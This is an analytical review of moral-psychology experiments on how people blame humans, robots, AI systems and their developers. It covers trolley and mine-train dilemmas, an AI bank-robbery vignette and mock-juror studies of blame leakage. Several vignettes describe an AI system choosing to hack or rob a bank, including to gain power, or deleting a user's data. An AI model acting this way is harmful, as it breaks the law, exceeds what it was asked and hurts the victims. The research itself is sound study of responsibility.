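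Nyholm and Smids have identified several such differences. Thomson's cases don't show how a car should weigh a 1 per cent risk to a pedestrian, or who should pay if it hits him. But some distinctions in the trolley literature are still relevant. Dietmar Hübner and Lucie White argue that Foot's and Thomson's early papers help to explain why it matters whether someone is already involved in a dangerous situation. The car therefore has a reason to avoid hitting the elderly man on the pavement, who had nothing to do with the truck.

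Trolley cases are probably most useful for testing proposed rules for machines. Suppose engineers plan to program their cars to minimise the expected number of deaths. They can imagine a runaway truck heading for five people, and an empty self-driving car that could stop the truck by pushing a smaller car, with one person inside, into the truck's path. The rule would require the self-driving car to do this. Engineers who find that unacceptable have learned that their rule leaves something out, even if none of their cars will ever be in that position.

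## How people judge machines that cause harm

Engineers who test their rules on imagined cases rely on their own reactions, which the public may not share. Psychologists have therefore given such cases to thousands of ordinary people and asked who caused the harm, who deserves blame and what the machine should have done. In most of these experiments, groups of online volunteers read slightly different versions of the same case, so researchers can see which details change people's judgments.

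### Who caused the bank robbery?

Carro and Lagnado asked British and American volunteers to rate, from 0 to 100, how far Henry Brown and his AI system had each caused the losses, how much blame each deserved and how well each could have foreseen what happened. Fifty people read the basic story, in which Brown asks for money and the system decides to hack the bank. On average they gave the system 78 for blame and Brown 45.

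About 160 other people each read one of three versions, which differed in how much the system decided for itself. Each cell shows the system's average rating first and Brown's second.

| Version | Cause | Blame | Foresight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown orders the system to hack the bank | 62 / 82 | 47 / 87 | 52 / 81 |
| Brown asks for money and the system chooses hacking | 80 / 51 | 74 / 50 | 69 / 42 |
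| Brown mentions his political plans and the system robs the bank to gain power | 78 / 48 | 73 / 49 | 69 / 41 |

The system carries out the robbery in every version, so the ratings can't depend only on who directly caused the harm. People seem to have cared mostly about who chose the hacking. Whether the system also chose its own goal made almost no difference.

The bottom row is odd because Brown gets about as much blame for talking about his campaign as for giving a careless order, and it is hard to see what he did wrong by talking. Perhaps people gave him a middling score only because the story mentioned him.

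Carro and Lagnado then reversed the roles. In one version, the AI system tells Brown to "generate money quickly" and he decides to rob the bank. People rated Brown's blame at 94 and the system's at 26. When Brown gave the order and the system decided to rob the bank, they rated the system's blame at 74 and Brown's at 50. So people blamed the human more than the machine both for giving the order and for deciding to rob the bank.

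The ratings for cause followed the same pattern. The system got 27 for giving the order that led Brown to rob the bank, while Brown got 51 for giving the system the same order. This fits Hart and Honoré's idea that a free human act breaks the chain of causation. A machine's choice also seems to weaken the chain, but much less.

Another 160 people read versions that included the system's developer. In one, the developer skips security tests, Brown makes his vague request, and the system chooses hacking. The developer got 82 for blame, the system 68 and Brown 36. Brown had scored 50 in the story without the developer. His score was lower even though the version with the developer also said that he went shopping and left the system unsupervised, which should have made him look worse, if anything. The system's score didn't fall significantly.

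In the other version, the developer knows that the system can attack banks but releases it anyway, and Brown orders the robbery. People gave Brown a blame score of 88, the developer 78 and the system 49. They blamed this reckless developer about as much as the negligent one who skipped the tests. The comparison isn't clean, though, because Brown is a criminal only in this version and may have drawn some blame away from the developer.

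Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025), in *Who's to Blame?*, found less difference in how people judge humans and machines. People in their studies blamed whichever one had broken a norm, human or machine, and blaming either one reduced blame for the other. In Carro and Lagnado's experiment, by contrast, adding a guilty developer reduced blame for Brown but not for the system.

### Did the machine do it on purpose?

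In 2003 the philosopher Joshua Knobe published an experiment on how people use the word "intentionally". In his story, a company's vice-president tells the chairman that a new programme will increase profits but harm the environment. The chairman answers that he doesn't care about the environment and only wants to make money. The programme goes ahead and the environment suffers. When asked, 82 per cent of people said the chairman had harmed the environment intentionally. When Knobe changed "harm" to "help", only 23 per cent said the chairman had helped it intentionally.

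This *side-effect effect* is puzzling because the chairman has the same knowledge and indifference in both stories. By Foot's definition, he intends neither effect. Oblique intent doesn't explain the difference either, since he is equally sure of both results. People seem more willing to call a side effect intentional if they think it is bad.

When people say a robot harmed somebody intentionally, they may therefore mean only that it knew about the harm and went ahead. For example, they might say Brown's system intentionally cost the bank money in refunds, even though its plan didn't depend on the refunds. Such answers are poor evidence that people think machines have goals, and even poorer evidence that machines actually have them.

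Michael Stuart and Markus Kneer studied guilty states of mind more directly in their 2021 paper "Guilty artificial minds". In their story about farming, a human, a company or a robot knowingly took a risk of serious harm. People attributed fairly similar states of mind to all three but, as Carro and Lagnado report, blamed the robot less than the human or the company for the same decision.

Stuart and Kneer also found that people blamed the robot less when the harm actually happened than when it didn't. People usually blame humans more when harm happens. If two drivers run the same red light, for example, the one who hits someone usually gets more blame. Perhaps people are willing to criticise a robot when little is at stake, but look for a responsible human once somebody is hurt.

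*Why people judge humans differently from machines* (2022) reports that people judge a machine more as they would a human if they think it has more agency, roughly the ability to plan and act, but not if they think it has a greater capacity to feel. Véliz, who argues that only beings with feelings can be moral agents, would say that these people are focusing on the wrong ability.

### The repairman and the robot

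Malle and colleagues ran the first experiments comparing how people morally judge humans and robots, using the mine train story with 316 participants. People expected the robot, more than the human repairman, to sacrifice one miner to save four, and they blamed the robot more than the repairman for doing nothing. They generally thought the repairman was permitted to divert the train, yet they blamed him more for diverting it than for doing nothing.

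"Robot" could mean almost anything to the participants, so Malle and Scheutz added drawings of a human, a mechanical-looking robot, a humanoid robot or a stationary AI system in *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?* Participants rated blame on a sliding scale from "none at all" to "the most blame possible". The table shows how much more they blamed each agent for intervening than for doing nothing, so a negative number means more blame for doing nothing.

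| Experiment | Human | Robot |
|---|---|---|
| 633 people; mechanical robot, neutral wording | +20 | −7 |
| 941 people; mechanical robot | +18 | +13 |
| 423 people; those who saw no picture | +31 | 0 |
| 423 people; those who saw a mechanical robot or a human | +18 | −5 |

The experiment with 941 people did not repeat the earlier result, because participants blamed the mechanical robot clearly more for intervening. In the experiment with 423 people, where the agent could stop the train by dropping a heavy cart onto the track, the contrast between human and robot returned but was weak. Neither of the two comparisons in the bottom rows quite reaches the usual threshold for statistical significance in a standard two-sided test.

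People judged the humanoid robot and the stationary AI system much as they judged the human. Malle and Scheutz conclude that a robot's appearance affects moral judgment. They may be right, but when they directly compared the two robots in the experiment with 633 people, the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

The contrast between human and mechanical robot also depended on the story's wording. It appeared in the version where the agent might "switch" the train onto the side rail, but not in the version where the agent might direct the train "toward the single miner", though both describe the same act.

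Between 23 and 36 per cent of participants rejected the question, saying that a machine couldn't deserve blame or that its programmers should get it instead. Some of them gave the robot a blame rating of zero, which lowered its average even though they may not have approved of what it did.

### Why the results conflict

Some of the disagreement between studies comes from asking people different questions. According to *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas*, the psychologist Takanori Komatsu found that neither the type of agent nor its choice affected whether people called the act morally wrong. Malle and Scheutz didn't find a reliable contrast for wrongness in 2015 either, only for blame. The two judgments can differ because someone can think an act is permissible and still blame the person who did it, or think it's wrong and excuse them.

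Komatsu later worked with Malle and Scheutz to compare Japan and the United States. Their paper, *Blaming the Reluctant Robot*, reports that people in both countries blame robots more than humans for failing to intervene.

Malle's view of the evidence has also changed. *The Alignment Target Problem* (Chen and Xie, 2026) summarises a 2025 review of thirteen studies by Malle and his co-authors. The review found that people apply similar norms to humans and robots in these dilemmas. The main difference is that they blame humans less for doing nothing. This suggests that people sympathise with a repairman who can't bring himself to kill somebody, but not with a robot that fails to act. It gives less support to the idea that people want robots to maximise the number of survivors.

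In other dilemmas, people don't always want a machine to save the greater number. In eight experiments with 3,752 people, described in *Innocence over utilitarianism*, a rescuer had to save either one innocent victim or two people who had caused the accident. People judged a robot more favourably for saving the innocent victim. In one version, described in *Moral Uncanny Valley revisited*, the two were drunk and had caused an emergency at sea. People accepted either choice from a human lifeguard but condemned the robot for saving the drunk pair. Chen and Xie also cite work by Kneer and Viehoff on scarce resources, in which people wanted an AI system to put fairness ahead of total welfare more often than they wanted a human to.

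*Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming* describes a dilemma in which a drone pilot must either launch a strike on terrorists, which may kill a child, or cancel it, which may allow an attack. People blamed the human pilot far more for cancelling than for launching, but blamed artificial agents about equally for either choice. In the mine dilemma, people instead blame the human more for intervening. One plausible reason for the difference is that a pilot who cancels a strike goes against his superiors, whereas nobody has told the repairman what to do.

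Studies of car crashes also conflict. The same paper cites one in which people held an autonomous vehicle less responsible than a human driver for an equally serious accident, and another in which they blamed the automation and its designers more. So there is probably no general answer to whether people are harsher on machines. It depends on the story, what the researchers ask and perhaps what the machine looks like.

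### Judging the engineers

Most of these stories don't mention who made the robot. Chen and Xie added its makers to the mine story. They recruited 1,002 American adults in August 2025, gave each person one of four versions, and asked whether diverting the train was permissible and whether the agent should do it.

| Whom participants judged | Permissible | Should do it |
|---|---|---|
| A repairman | 71.1% | 73.1% |
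| A robot | 71.1% | 78.7% |
| A robot that the company's engineers had programmed | 61.8% | 68.3% |
| The engineers, for programming the robot to divert the train | 62.9% | 65.3% |

In every version, a majority approved of sacrificing the single miner, but mentioning the engineers reduced support. The clearest difference was that 78.7 per cent thought the robot should divert the train, while 65.3 per cent thought the engineers should program it to. Chance would rarely produce a gap that large. The comparisons with the repairman are less certain, and several just miss the usual threshold for statistical significance.

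Chen and Xie found no significant difference between the repairman and the robot, but this doesn't show that people judge them alike. Given the sample size, the true gap on what each should do could be anywhere from about 2 points in the repairman's favour to 13 in the robot's. Chen and Xie also described the choice as directing the train toward the single miner, and similar wording had removed the contrast in Malle and Scheutz's experiment. Chen and Xie didn't ask about blame, where earlier studies had found the clearest differences.

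Chen and Xie suggest two reasons why people are stricter about engineers. People may accept a sacrifice in an emergency but object to making it a standing policy, or they may object to giving a machine such decisions at all. The second explanation fits the nine studies in Bigman and Gray's *People are averse to machines making moral decisions*. Participants didn't want machines to make moral decisions in driving, law, medicine or war, partly because machines lack a complete mind.

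Neither reason fits well with the argument that a sacrifice is easier to justify in advance. If people reasoned like the five miners who draw lots for the side track, they would approve of the engineers more readily than of the repairman. But Chen and Xie's story doesn't mention lots, and participants may have assumed that the same man always works on the side track.

Another 89 people, about 9 per cent of the sample, said that diverting the train was impermissible but that the agent should do it anyway. They may have been confused. Chen and Xie suggest, more charitably, that the duty to save four people can override the rule against killing without cancelling it. That is close to what Williams and Tessman mean by a moral remainder.

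### Where the machine's blame goes

An American court can't find an AI system at fault, because the system isn't a legal person. If jurors think the system deserves 15 per cent of the blame, they have to give that 15 per cent to somebody else. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied whom jurors choose.

In the experiment, 199 Americans acted as mock jurors. Each read two of four stories about accidents involving generative AI, such as one in which a system deletes business data that the victim had neglected to back up. The jurors first divided the fault among the victim, the user, the company that deployed the system and the system. The researchers then told them that the system couldn't bear legal fault and asked them to divide the fault again among the other three.

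About 36 per cent of jurors assigned the system some fault in at least one story. They faulted it much more often in the two stories where the company had helped to cause the harm (37 and 40 per cent of answers) than in the two where it hadn't (10 and 16 per cent). Some may not have separated the machine from the company behind it. One said the system had deleted the files but could do so only if the company's settings allowed it.

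Three jurors show what can happen to the machine's share. In a story about a leaked manuscript, they all began by giving the victim 10 per cent of the fault, the company 40, the user 35 and the system 15. Their second answers were very different:

| What the juror did with the system's 15 per cent | Victim | Company | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave it all to the company | 10% | 55% | 35% |
| Raised everyone's share in proportion | 12% | 47% | 41% |
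| Moved fault towards the victim and the user | 25% | 30% | 45% |

If the victim had lost $100,000 and the court deducted her share of the fault, she could recover $90,000 under the first answer but only $75,000 under the last.

Nguyen and colleagues call this *blame leakage*. By their broader measure, the victim or the user ended up with a larger share in 71 of the 97 answers that had blamed the system (73 per cent). But this counts the juror who raised everyone's share in proportion, though she hadn't changed her mind about how the people compared. When Nguyen and colleagues allowed for this, the victim or the user still gained in 26 of 95 answers (27 per cent).

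The lower figure is better evidence that victims and users lose out unfairly, but it may still be too high. No group of jurors divided the fault twice with the system available both times, so we don't know how many would have changed their answers anyway. The higher figure measures a problem only if the company should take on all of its machine's fault. Nguyen and colleagues give legal reasons for this view but don't commit to it.

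The fault that jurors assigned to the system had little connection with how much they thought the AI systems they use every day could plan or feel. Some who blamed it applied the ordinary legal test of whether it had taken reasonable care.

When somebody has to pay for the harm, the machine's share of the blame shifts to a person or a company, and sometimes to the victim. This is a problem for Floridi's hope that people will be less likely to look for a scapegoat if they can identify the machine as the source of the harm. Identifying the machine may still help when its share of the blame can stay with it.

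### Are these judgments evidence about responsibility?

In the bank story, people rated the AI system's blame at 74 out of 100 on average. Véliz and Johnson would say it deserves none. These ratings alone can't show who is right, and Chen and Xie accept that such data can't establish moral truths.

Still, it would be strange to ignore what people think, because causation and blame are everyday ideas and philosophers from Foot onwards have tested their theories against people's judgments about cases. We would want a very good reason to accept a theory of responsibility that conflicted with nearly everyone's considered judgments.

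Many of these judgments don't look considered. Carro and Lagnado told one group of participants that Brown's system had two parts, a language model that planned the robbery and a tool that carried it out. Brown's average blame score fell from 50 to 28, though he had done the same thing. A more detailed description of the software can't reduce the blame he deserves. People's answers also varied with a robot's appearance and with whether the story said "switch" or "direct", and neither can affect what the robot or its makers deserve.

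Other changes to the story affected blame in ways that make more sense. People blamed Brown much more when he ordered the robbery than when the system thought of it, and they blamed a developer who had skipped safety tests. These reactions fit the conditions philosophers set for blame, which are control and knowledge. The experiments are therefore better evidence about which facts matter to responsibility than about how much blame anyone deserves.

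The same distinction helps with the mine case. Every real robot has makers, so telling people that engineers programmed the robot adds a relevant fact, and a judgment that takes the makers into account is presumably better than one that ignores them. The two judgments are also hard to act on together, because a robot can divert trains only if a company builds it to. But the lower support for the engineers may reflect distrust of companies as much as moral insight, so it isn't a strong reason to leave the four miners to die.

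It is also unclear what people mean when they blame a machine. Someone who gives Brown's system 74 points may think it deserves to suffer, or may just be angry about the robbery. She may also mean that the system was the source of the harm and needs fixing, which is all Floridi and Sanders mean by "accountable". A scale from 0 to 100 can't distinguish between these. Researchers would learn more by also asking what should happen next, for example whether somebody should repair the system, delete it, apologise or pay.

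Whether the judgments are correct matters less for predicting how people will react. A confused juror can cost a victim money, and companies need to know how the public will see their robots. But rating a story online differs from sitting on a jury, and most of the participants were American. Their attitudes may also change as they use AI more. Chen and Xie found no sign that people who knew more about AI judged the mine train differently, but they compared people at one moment, which doesn't show how a whole society will change.

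Carro and Lagnado go further and conclude that their results run counter to the idea of a responsibility gap, because people still hold humans responsible when a machine acts on its own. But every developer in their stories had either skipped the tests or ignored the test results, whereas Matthias and Sparrow were worried about harm that happens even though everybody was careful. Even if people also blamed a careful developer, that wouldn't show that she deserved it. Danaher would expect people to blame her, since he predicted that they would look for someone to punish when nobody is to blame.
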